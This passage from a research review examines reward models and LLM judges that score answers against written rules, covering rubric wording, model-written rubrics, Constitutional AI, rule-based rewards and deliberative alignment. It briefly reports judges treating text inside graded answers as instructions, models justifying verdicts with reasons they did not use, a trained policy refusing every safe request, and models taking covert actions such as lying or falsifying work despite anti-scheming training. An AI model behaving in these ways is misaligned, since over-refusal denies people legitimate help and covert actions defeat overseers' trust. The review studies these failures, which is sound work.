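Other text in the input can also weaken a rule's effect. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges moved towards earlier scores shown with the answer, even when the prompt told them to ignore those scores. *SoK* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading in law, points out that a judge may also treat text inside the graded answer as an instruction.

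### Whether written reasons reveal the rule a model used

Someone who asks a chatbot for a rhyming poem can check whether the poem rhymes, but a reward model's score doesn't show which rule produced it. A generative reward model seems to solve this problem, because it gives an explanation with its verdict.

A model can choose the right answer for bad reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for adverts of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. Human experts preferred answer B, partly because answer A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. o3 counted the characters and noticed the missing name, and it gave three of the experts' four reasons in all. o3-mini gave none of them and instead credited B for its heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its emoji.

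Of 19 models, even the best gave only about 40% of the reasons that human experts had given. But each model could list only a few reasons, and some that the experts left out may still have been valid. The comparison between models is more informative. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but it matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds the same mismatch and explains why it is common when a model compares two texts. With only two options, a bad argument leads to the right one half the time, whereas in mathematics it rarely leads to the right answer because there are so many possible wrong ones.

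Training reward models on final verdicts can make their reasons worse. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that write their own list of criteria for a question, decide which answer is better on each, and then choose a winner. If such a model prefers answer A because it is longer, it can justify choosing A by marking it as better on every criterion. If the label is also A, the model receives the full reward, even if B was better on half the criteria.

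The paper compares several ways of training on HelpSteer3, a set of answers with detailed human feedback. The last column gives accuracy on the criteria that the model and the human feedback had in common.

| Training | Accuracy of final verdict | Accuracy on individual criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, the starting point | 72.75 | 58.62 |
| Reinforcement learning on final verdicts only | 74.93 | 54.28 |
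| STEP-GRM, the full method | 76.68 | 65.75 |
| STEP-GRM without the criterion checker | 75.56 | 56.45 |
| STEP-GRM without reference rubrics | 76.15 | 63.37 |

Rewarding only the final verdict raised verdict accuracy by about two points but lowered accuracy on individual criteria by more than four. A developer who tracked only verdict accuracy would think the reward model had improved.

STEP-GRM, the proposed remedy, adds two things to the training. The first is a separate checker model with fixed parameters. It receives the two answers and a single criterion, and decides which answer is better on that criterion or whether they tie. It never receives the reward model's final verdict, so it can't copy that verdict. The reward model earns extra reward for each criterion on which it agrees with the checker. The second addition is a set of good reference rubrics, which guide the reward model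 towards relevant criteria during training but are not provided when it is used. Accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.75%, and the checker contributed most of the gain.

This is a real improvement, but it has limits. The checker learned from complete evaluations written by a larger model. If that model tended to favour the eventual winner on every criterion, the checker's training labels could contain the same bias. The reward also has no term that ties the final verdict to the criteria, so a model could judge each criterion well and still pick the winner on other grounds. And because STEP-GRM writes its own criteria, the experiment doesn't test whether a model follows a developer's rule, though a model that adjusts its own criteria to fit a verdict could presumably do the same to someone else's.

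Wang, Liu and colleagues tried a related remedy. They rewarded a reward model only when its verdict was right, and gave it more reward the better its reasons matched the human ones. Its share of matching reasons was 37%, compared with 25% when it was trained on verdicts alone. Its verdicts were also more accurate, so there doesn't seem to be a trade-off between better reasons and accuracy.

Neither method establishes that the stated reasons produced the verdict. Chehbouni and colleagues found that none of the studies they examined of judges that generate explanations had tested this. Latent Policy Guard is a warning, because it identified the right clause but gave nearly the same verdict without that clause. Changing the rule and scoring again is still a better test than reading the explanation.

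### Stronger models and better training

Much of this evidence comes from small or dated models, so the problem may fade in newer, larger ones. An experiment on factual questions supports this. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judge models to mark an answer correct if it matched a reference answer, then replaced the references with wrong ones. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

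The older judges had understood the task. Their accuracy hardly fell when the replacement matched what they already believed, so the errors came from the conflict with their own knowledge. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, about what GPT-4o scored. The same conflict arises in practice when facts change after a model's training ends, except that the reference is then right and the judge is out of date.

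Reasoning seems to matter more than size. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% with the replaced references, while the version trained to reason scored 85.2%. Asking ordinary judges to think step by step helped little. Sadhu and colleagues did find that step-by-step reasoning avoided rule blindness when none of the fast detectors did. Larger models were sometimes worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models' own knowledge may be harder to override. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the reversed scale affected a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters more than one with 27 billion on four of the five benchmarks.

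The other reason for optimism is reversal training, which had a large effect on Mistral RM. But the conflicts in that training were between two reasonable standards, and the model still went only halfway when a rule demanded a plainly worse answer. Training on pairs of one strong and one weak answer, labelled under rules that favour each in turn, might help the model follow such rules more fully, but none of these teams trained a reward model that way. Other training can undo the benefit, since Xiong and colleagues found that judges trained to get reasoning problems right became less sensitive to conflicts between criteria.

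So the reply is right about the best current judges, which follow a rule that contradicts their defaults far more often than the models of 2024 did. It is less reassuring for reinforcement learning, where long reasoning before every score takes a lot of compute. The models that use little enough compute, scalar reward models and guards that answer in a single pass, have some of the worst results in these tests. Before using one, a developer can measure the problem by collecting pairs on which the rule and the model's default disagree and measuring accuracy on those pairs alone.

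## Who writes the rule and what its wording leaves open

A reward model can follow a rule perfectly and still train a policy badly, because the rule may not express what its author wanted. Unlike someone using a chatbot, the author can't easily check the results and reword the rule. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a fairly small policy on 21,627 prompts with six answers to each, so their reward model had to score about 130,000 answers, more than anyone would read.

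Unlike InstructGPT's contractors, a reward model can't ask what a guideline means, so the rule's author has to settle the important cases in advance. The author usually writes the rule before reading any answers, although people often revise their criteria once they have read some. Where the wording leaves a case open, the reward model still has to produce a score, and it will probably resolve the same ambiguity the same way thousands of times.

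### Misapplied rules and wrong rules

The two-part error bound of Pitis and colleagues separates a reward model's mistakes from its author's, and it takes only a few steps to derive. Let I be the rule the author intends and W the rule as written. For two answers A and B, let Δ(I) be the correct score gap (A's score minus B's) under the intended rule. Let D(I) and D(W) be the gaps the reward model would give under each rule. The author wants Δ(I) and gets D(W), so the error is

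|Δ(I) − D(W)|.

Subtracting D(I) and adding it back changes nothing:

|[Δ(I) − D(I)] + [D(I) − D(W)]|.

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

|Δ(I) − D(W)| ≤ |Δ(I) − D(I)| + |D(I) − D(W)|.

The application error, |Δ(I) − D(I)|, measures how badly the model applies the right rule. The wrong-rule error, |D(I) − D(W)|, measures how much receiving a different rule changes its scores.

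Suppose a user asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach. Answer A explains how to dilute it. Answer B adds a warning never to mix it with ammonia. The author wants short answers that keep safety warnings, but writes only "prefer short answers". Under the intended rule B should win by 2, so Δ(I) = −2. If the model would give D(I) = −1.5 and D(W) = 1, the application error is 0.5, the wrong-rule error is 2.5, and the total is 3. The answer without the warning wins. (The two errors add up exactly here because they push in the same direction. When they push in opposite directions they partly cancel, and the total is below the bound.)

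A perfect model would give the correct −2 under the intended rule and, under "prefer short answers", a correct lead for A of, say, 1.4. The application error would then be zero, but the total error would grow to 3.4 because the better model follows the faulty rule more closely. Better training can reduce the application error, including cases where a model disregards a clear rule, but it can't add what the author forgot to write in the rule.

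A vague rule has several possible readings, and for this case Pitis and colleagues give a more general bound:

Σ_P p(P) · |Δ(P) − D(P)| + Σ_P |D(P)| · |p(P) − q(P)|,

where p(P) is the probability that the author means reading P and q(P) is the weight the model gives it. Take the rule "prefer helpful answers" and the earlier pair in which the short answer led by 1.5 for brevity and trailed by 1.6 for detail. If the author means brevity with probability 0.8 and the model weights both readings equally, the wrong-rule term is 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.93, even if the model applies each reading perfectly. The short answer should lead by 0.88. The model puts it behind by 0.05.

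Pitis and colleagues tested their trained reward model on Chatbot Arena votes. Without a rule, it agreed with 77.2% of the votes. When GPT-4 guessed a rule from the prompt and the two answers, agreement rose only to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer had won, its rule raised agreement to 90.9%. This suggests that not knowing the voter's standard caused more than half of the original errors. That is probably an overestimate, because someone who knows the winner can write a rule that practically names it.

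A developer could also infer the rule from labelled examples. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer the profiles of their five invented users from some of each user's labels. With no profile, the reward model agreed with the users' labels 52.8% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 63.7% with a profile inferred from two labels, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 labels, and 80.3% with the true profile. Real people are less consistent than a language model playing a role, so they would probably need to label more pairs.

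### Changing only the words

Yu and colleagues tested the effect of a rule's wording on the hard section of RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are longer and better formatted than the right ones. They kept RewardAnything's parameters fixed and changed only the rule.

Five rules varied the priority of length and correctness: length only, length first, both equally, correctness first and correctness only. Accuracy was 82.5% with correctness only and 81.6% with correctness first and length as a tie-breaker. Giving both equal weight lowered accuracy considerably. Three more rules varied clarity. The vague one was "Good responses are preferred." Another, "Good responses should be accurate and detailed," listed two objectives. The most explicit rule put correctness first, then detail, then formatting, and it worked best. The bare list of objectives sometimes did worse than the vague rule.

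Yu and colleagues think that a list of objectives without priorities may confuse the model because it has to balance them itself. But the exact wordings suggest that the model may have been following the rule. The equal-weight rule ends by ranking short, concise responses as the worst, and the correct answer in these pairs is the short one. The phrase "accurate and detailed" also includes a quality that the wrong answer has. The benchmark marks the longer answer as wrong whatever the rule was, so a low score here can reflect good rule-following.

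The most explicit rule also states that a correct, concise response always beats an incorrect, detailed one, which describes exactly the pairs in this section. The people who wrote it knew that correctness would conflict with detail, but a developer who hasn't read the policy's answers often won't know what conflict to expect.

Yu and colleagues' main result on RM-Bench mostly concerns the application error. Given the same accuracy-first rule, RewardAnything scored 86.4% overall and Qwen3-8B, its starting model, scored 75.0%, so the difference comes from training. The scores also show how much an accuracy-first standard can matter. RewardAnything lost only 5 points between the easy section, where style favours the correct answer, and the hard one. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary scalar reward model, fell from 89.3% to 52.6%.

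Even wordings that seem equivalent can give different results. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned 185 principles from AI research and psychology into instructions for choosing between two responses. A judge built on Llama-3-8B applied each instruction to 1,800 conversations in which people had chosen a response. Positive wordings such as "most reliable" matched people's choices better than negative ones such as "least unreliable", and principles about behaviour matched them better than principles about character traits.

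However, when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on such principles, it followed the negatively worded ones better. A policy may therefore not learn best from the phrasing that helps a judge agree with people. Llama-3-8B was a small model even in 2025, and stronger judges may be less sensitive to double negatives.

### One general rule or many specific ones

An author who can't foresee every case might write one broad rule and leave the details to the model. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles against each of five traits that a chatbot's statements might show: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. They used Constitutional AI to turn these principles into preference labels, then trained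 a 175-billion-parameter reward model on the labels. For a second reward model, they used principles whose only criterion was what is best for humanity.

The general version was slightly worse at discouraging the targeted traits. But it was better than a reward model trained on human feedback at detecting ordinary harmful content, which its principles never mentioned. Crowdworkers judged a policy trained with it to be almost as harmless as one trained with principles aimed at such harms. Only the largest models generalised this well from the short principle, but models have improved a lot since 2023, so size is probably less of an obstacle now.

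As usual with Constitutional AI, the principles influenced these reward models only through the labels. The experiment therefore shows how a labelling model interprets a broad principle. This is still relevant because any model that scores by "what is best for humanity" has to interpret that phrase. Kundu and colleagues warn that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the model fills in the meaning from its training data, which may favour perspectives common in that data, and that this is hard to notice before deployment.

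Adding rules narrows the discretion only if the rules cover different things. Kyrychenko and colleagues reduced a set of 58 principles to 15 by grouping those that led to similar judgments of responses, and the model trained on the 15 kept its performance on tests of safety and reasoning. Several broad rules, combined with specific ones for conflicts the developer already knows about, seem likely to work better than a long list of near-duplicates.

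### When models write the rules

Writing a separate rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time, so many teams have a language model do it. Liu and Wang give an example in which the main failure came in writing the rule, before any response was scored. A user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. Human experts preferred the response that asked for one. Rubric-ARM, a pair of models that write and apply rubrics, produced a rule that the response must multiply the annual amount by the number of years, although the user had mentioned no annual amount. Its judge chose the response with a dollar figure in all six trials. That figure was also wrong, about $337,000 instead of $291,000 at the response's own assumed interest rate.

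Two studies compared model-written rules with no rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the comparison in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, before training DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model that writes its own principles. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) ran a similar test in *C2* on pairs from RM-Bench's hard section, using two reward models that reason before choosing. Both teams also identified the good rules, and Kawabata and Sugawara identified the bad ones too. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements.

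| Judge and test | No rules | Model-written rules | Good ones only | Bad ones only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, difficult chat | 76.1 | 75.9 | 77.8 | – |
| GPT-4o, instruction-following | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 | – |
| Gemma-2-27B, difficult chat | 59.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | – |
| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-following | 56.1 | 55.8 | 57.3 | – |
| Tulu3-8B, RM-Bench hard | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench hard | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

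Unselected rules made almost no difference, except for Gemma on difficult chat. Good rules helped, but bad ones greatly reduced performance. Qwen3-8B fell from 61.0% to 49.3% with bad rules, so it was following them even when they were misleading.

The gains from good rules are overstated, though, because both selections relied on known correct judgments, which nobody has when training a new policy. The DeepSeek team kept principles that had led GPT-4o to the correct scores, and Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

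To deal with bad rubrics, Kawabata and Sugawara train a model to recognise them. For each labelled pair, a model writes 16 rubrics, and they measure how much each one changes the probability that a judge assigns to the correct answer. They use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train two models. One learns to write helpful rubrics, and the other learns to check whether a rubric is helpful and to judge without it if it isn't. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 74.7% for the ordinary reasoning reward model to 78.5%, about the same as using rubrics from a model four times larger (78.4%). With Tulu3-8B, the method reached 58.3%, far below the 70.4% achieved with the larger model's rubrics.

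Training a reward model to ignore misleading rubrics, meaning those that move its verdict away from the labelled preference, is useful for predicting ordinary preferences but would not suit a developer with unusual requirements. If annotators preferred long answers, a developer's rule asking for brevity would count as misleading, and the reward model would learn to ignore it.

Rubrics can also fail because their author hasn't seen the answers. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that rubrics written from the question alone often require superficial features and miss what separates the responses. Rubric-ARM's judge was more accurate without its rubrics than with them. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a gap that is more dangerous for training, in which a generated rubric omits an essential criterion and a poor response earns full marks.

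### Selecting criteria

A model may generate a criterion that is then left out of the final list. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had a model write criteria for legal and business reviews, such as checking a vendor's contract against internal policies. They searched the documents in several ways (by contract clause, by company or person named, and by stated fact) and collected between 336 and 478 criteria per task. These pools covered 87.6% of the criteria that senior professionals had written. When a program picked the 60 most promising criteria without access to the professionals' list, coverage fell to 34.9%, although 60 criteria picked with access to the list covered the full 87.6%.

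The program ranked a criterion higher the more it resembled others in the pool, so it tended to pick the same requirement several times. Some of the gap therefore comes from a crude selector, though two attempts at pruning with a language model gave worse overall results. A single request to the same model produced a list that covered 78% on average across the three task types, so unless that list was much longer than 60 criteria, it was a better rubric than the selected 60. The final test had only four tasks, and a language model decided which criteria matched. Still, the result fits the other studies in that plausible criteria are now easy to generate, but it is harder to know which ones matter for the task at hand.

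### Hard rules and qualitative principles

Some criteria leave much less to interpretation than others. ReVeR, Liu and Wang's reward model, divides its rubrics into hard rules, which an answer either satisfies or breaks, and principles, which get a score from 0 to 100. The total is

(number of hard rules satisfied) + (sum of principle scores) / (101 × number of principles).

Principles always add less than 1 to the score, so they can never outweigh a hard rule and only affect the ranking of answers that satisfy the same number of hard rules.

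One prompt required the response to contain the letter p at least 15 times. ReVeR's judge ran a short program, counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other, and scored them 3.10 and 2.00. Rubric-ARM wrote the same rule, but its judge only read the responses and preferred the one with 13 in all six trials. A precise rule removes most of the doubt about what it means, but the model still needs a reliable way to check it.

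Across the reward-model benchmarks, hard rules left 41–42% of pairs tied. In those pairs, the principles favoured the preferred answer only 58–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a set of instruction-following prompts, accuracy was 75.8% when hard rules decided the pair and 43.4% when principles did.

Part of this difference arises because two responses that satisfy the same number of explicit requirements are often close in quality, which makes them harder for any method to separate. The judge also had only 4 billion parameters. But principles that do little better than guessing add a lot of noise to a reward, so developers should usually turn a vague quality into something checkable when they can.

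The spread of a rule's ratings may show how much to trust the rule. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Llama3-70B rate about 70,000 pairs of responses under ten safety rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less often the response people preferred got the higher rating, with a correlation of −0.93. *ENCORE* therefore weights each rule in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is the entropy of its ratings, a measure of that spread. A rule with an entropy of 1 gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2.

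Ten rules are a small sample. The formula also gives the highest weight to a rule that rates every response the same, because such a rule has zero entropy, even though it can't distinguish between responses. Low entropy is at best a warning sign to combine with other checks.

### Transparency and discretion

Advocates often argue that written rules are more transparent than preference data. Kyrychenko and colleagues make this point about constitutions, whose principles anyone can read. The claim is largely right about the developer's intentions. Nobody could work out from a million preference pairs whether the annotators meant length to break ties, but a developer can state this in a sentence that critics can object to and that takes a minute to change.

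The rule "Prefer responses that are best for humanity" is easy to read, but a reader can learn little from it about how a model will score an answer on euthanasia or immigration. Preference data has an advantage here because each pair records a decision about a concrete case, even if the reason is missing.

A readable rubric can also become less faithful without losing accuracy. Liu and Wang trained ReVeR's rubric writer further by rewarding it whenever the preferred answer scored strictly higher. Ties received no reward, so the writer shifted towards principles, which break ties. On instruction-following prompts, hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5% of its criteria, as general qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Agreement with rubrics written by experts fell from 46.3 to 38.1 on a 100-point scale, while accuracy in predicting preferences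 rose slightly, from 61.0% to 62.1%. Checking only the accuracy, or reading only the new rubrics, which seem sensible on their own, would not have revealed the change.

A written rule probably works best with a few dozen labelled cases that show how its author wants it applied. Pitis and colleagues' experiment with 32 labels suggests that a set this small can carry a lot of information. The author could also reword the rule in ways that seem equivalent, score the same answers under each version, and read the pairs where the higher-scoring answer changes. In those pairs, the reward depends on the model's interpretation of the wording rather than on the author's intention.

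## Training a policy on rule-based scores compared with instructing it directly

A company that wants short answers can write "answer briefly" in its chatbot's system prompt in a minute and reword it later. If language models follow instructions well enough to make rule-conditioned reward models plausible, they may also follow a rule placed directly in the policy's prompt. Training the policy on rule-based scores is worth the extra work only if it does something that prompting doesn't.

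### What scores could add to a prompt

Training on scores may have an advantage because recognising an answer that follows a rule may be easier than writing one. In the test set that Yu and colleagues built for RewardAnything, every model that wrote answers had the rule in its system prompt, but some followed it better than others. In one example, the rule called for gentle teasing and the question was how to steal a PlayStation. One model earnestly refused and listed legal alternatives. Another opened with a joke and then listed the tools to use. RewardAnything scored these answers 1 and 2 out of 5, respectively, and gave 5 and 4 to two others that were playful and discouraged theft.

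If a policy with the rule in its prompt follows it 30% of the time, eight attempts at the same question have a 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%, chance of including at least one success. A judge that can spot the success can reward it, and training can then raise the 30%. But if the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts include a success less than 1% of the time, so there is almost nothing to reward. The judge also has to be accurate. Liu and Wang's principles did little better than guessing when hard rules left a tie, so they would be a weak training signal.

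A developer could use the same judge without any training by having the policy generate eight answers to every question and keeping the one the judge scores highest. This multiplies the compute needed for every answer, whereas training is done once.

Training can also make a behaviour persist after the rule is removed from the prompt. This saves space, which matters more for many pages of safety rules than for a two-word instruction to be brief. Context distillation can achieve the same persistence without a reward model. A developer has the policy answer with the rule in its prompt, then trains it to reproduce those answers without the rule. A fair test of training on scores therefore needs both context distillation and a plain prompt as baselines.

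The case for training is probably strongest when there are many rules and many situations, because models follow long lists of constraints less reliably. During training, a developer can score each answer by only the few rules that apply to it. A system prompt also appears in the same input as text from users, some of whom write jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

Few experiments compare a policy prompted with a rule to one trained on scores from the same rule. Researchers have mostly compared training methods with each other, so the evidence is largely indirect.

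### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI instructs a model directly before training it on scores. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a model trained only to be helpful. In one example, the model recommended an app when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The team then instructed it to criticise its answer according to one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer. After four rounds for each prompt, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones. The principles were no longer in the fine-tuning input, so this stage is close to context distillation.

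In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model compared the answers using a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it assigned to the two choices became the label. The team trained a reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the policy.

Crowdworkers found the policy significantly more harmless after the second stage than after the first. Training on scores therefore seems to add something beyond imitation, although some of the gain may come from additional training, since the second stage used almost a million extra prompts. In earlier work, Anthropic had distilled a prompt into its models before reinforcement learning, but Bai and colleagues dropped that step because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more.

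The final policy was also more harmless than one trained on human labels, but the comparison gave Constitutional AI an advantage. The team told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with a question over evasive ones, while the older human labels probably rewarded evasiveness.

The principles affected the reward model only through its labels, so changing one meant relabelling the data and training again. Bai and colleagues did this to discourage overreactions and accusations, and the answers seemed to improve.

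### Rule-Based Rewards

Labels can also fail to capture part of the rules. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from OpenAI. Annotators with months of experience received detailed guidelines on which requests a chatbot should refuse and how it should word the refusal. The team trained a reward model on the annotators' ratings and a policy on the reward model's scores, and the policy refused every safe request in the evaluation.

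This behavior came from an imbalance in the ratings, not from the guidelines. Annotators rated four model-written answers to each safe request, but only a third of these sets contained a refusal rated as bad. Across the data, refusals were rated good three times as often as they were rated bad. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but the imbalance was still enough to ruin the policy. The team repaired the data by adding refusals to the safe requests by hand.

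Their alternative keeps the rules in the reward calculation. They split the safety policy into short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A large language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R_total = R_helpful + Σ w_i · φ_i,

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ_i is mostly the probability of a statement (a few combine several statements), and w_i is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on whether the right response is to comply, refuse briefly or refuse with sympathy.

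The team fitted the weights to generated answers whose correct order follows from the rules. For each pair, the loss is

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer with bomb-making instructions and 1.5 to a polite refusal. The rule terms then have to favour the refusal by 1.5. Because this procedure fits the weights to the total, it also takes care of the different scales on which rule scores and preference scores fall.

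The team labelled only 518 answers by hand and used them to refine the prompts for the grading model. In the table, the first two result columns come from human evaluation, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The last column gives the share of answers to 790 unsafe prompts that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as safe. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

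| Reward used in training | No disallowed content | Safe requests answered | F1 | Passed on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 | 85.7 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 | 98.8 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 95.2 |

The rule-based policy refused far fewer safe requests than the one trained on human ratings. Its F1 score was 1.3 higher than that of the policy with no safety training, which is within the margin of error, but the difference on WildChat is large.

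Mu and colleagues also partly tested rule-based scores against instructions. They prompted a model with the desired behaviour to write ideal answers, then fine-tuned a policy to imitate them, which again resembles context distillation. After further reinforcement learning without the rule terms, the policy was moderately safer than one trained only for helpfulness. Including the rule terms made it safer still. The share of refusals in exactly the right style was 56.2% after imitation alone and 76.7% when rule-based rewards followed. A policy trained without the imitation step was safe but refused too much, so both steps helped.

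The prompted model wasn't fully reliable either, since the team filtered its answers and regenerated the ones that failed. But they didn't measure how often it failed, and none of the policies had the safety rules in its prompt during testing.

The method needs a capable grader. OpenAI's largest model, about the size of GPT-4, judged 93.6% of the statements correctly, while its smallest managed 43.8%. The behaviours were also easy to state. Mu and colleagues expect more trouble with qualities like how good an essay is, and suggest judging those with a few explicit rules combined with ordinary preference data.

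### Deliberative alignment

In both Constitutional AI and Rule-Based Rewards, the trained policy is not given the text of the rules and has to infer them from examples and scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the policy the text itself. OpenAI used this method for its o-series, its first models trained to reason at length before answering.

The procedure starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data. OpenAI sorts its prompts by safety category and puts the relevant part of its written policy in the system prompt. The model writes its reasoning and an answer, and a reward model, which is also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the system prompts from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason about it without being shown it. Finally,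 the same reward model scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

In one published example, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a porn site that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, the model decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the law, and concludes that it should refuse.

OpenAI reports that o1, trained with deliberative alignment, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing few harmless requests. The models differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment, let alone that of its reward model. The method combines instructing a policy with scoring it, since the first training examples come from an instructed model and training on the scores then improves on those examples.

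Later work tested how well the training lasts. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* applied the method to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, using a written specification against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or hiding rule violations. Covert actions became much rarer across 26 kinds of test unlike the training data but did not disappear, and later training for capability eroded some of the gains. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the unsafe answers that remain after the training to the base model. A trained-in rule therefore lasts beyond one conversation, but a developer has to test for it again after each further round of training, whereas the text of a rule in the system prompt stays in place after an update.

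### RewardAnything's case study

Yu and colleagues tried their reward model, RewardAnything, on a task that a prompt might handle. They wrote one long rule for a chatbot's behaviour on sensitive questions. The chatbot should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and soften its refusals with sympathy and alternatives. These goals partly conflict, and the rule was more complex than the 200 they had used to train and test the model.

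The team trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from a public safety data set, using RewardAnything's scores as the only reward. They trained a second copy the same way on scores from Skywork, the ordinary reward model that had done best on the safety part of RM-Bench. They needed no new preference data for either copy.

They tested the policies on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the untrained Qwen3-8B or the one trained with Skywork. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals offered an alternative. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. However, GPT-4.1 had helped label RewardAnything's training data, so the two models may favor similar writing.

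Skywork's model never received the rule, so the comparison shows that scoring by a suitable rule can beat scoring by a fixed standard. It provides little evidence about whether scores were needed at all. Yu and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, Qwen3-8B with the rule in its own system prompt, or a policy trained to imitate the answers it gives with that prompt. Either might have matched the result, since gentle refusals with alternatives are an ordinary thing to request in a system prompt.

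A third missing baseline is a run with the original Qwen3-8B as the judge. RewardAnything was trained from that model, which could have read the same rule and supplied the reward. Without that run, we can't tell how much RewardAnything's training benefits a policy. The case study is also interesting because the judge and the policy started from the same model. But the improvement can't be attributed to the judge having an easier task than the policy, since RewardAnything had learned from the judgements of much stronger models.

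### Checklist feedback

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to answering the objection, because the policy it trains already has the instruction. The method turns each user's request into a checklist, scores the policy's answers against it, and trains the policy on the result. In every test, the trained and untrained policies receive the same request, so any improvement is beyond what direct instruction achieves.

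The researchers started with 130,000 requests from WildChat. For each one, four small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct listed the ways an answer could fail. Each item on the list became a yes-or-no question with a weight from 0 to 100. For the request "make a sentence with 'dense'", the checklist questions are whether the sentence contains the word (weight 100) and whether it is coherent and grammatical (weight 75).

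The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each request. The 72-billion-parameter model scored each answer on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item, they included the program's verdict in the average. An answer's total is the weighted mean of its item scores. For example, an answer that scores 100 for the word and 60 for grammar gets (100 × 100 + 75 × 60) / 175, or about 83.

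The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer more probable relative to the other and needs no separate reinforcement learning loop. The table compares the result with other ways of training the same policy. The FollowBench figures are the share of answers that met every constraint.

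| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Copying the 72B model's answers | 69.8 | 73.5 | 69.9 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| 72B judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
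| Checklist feedback | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only checklist feedback improved all five scores, though Skywork's reward model did better on the two general tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The gains from checklist feedback range from about one point on IFEval to six on InFoBench. Training on scores seems to help most where instructions alone work worst. On the hardest of FollowBench's five levels, the share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 54.4% to 61.8%, while on the easiest it rose by about one point.

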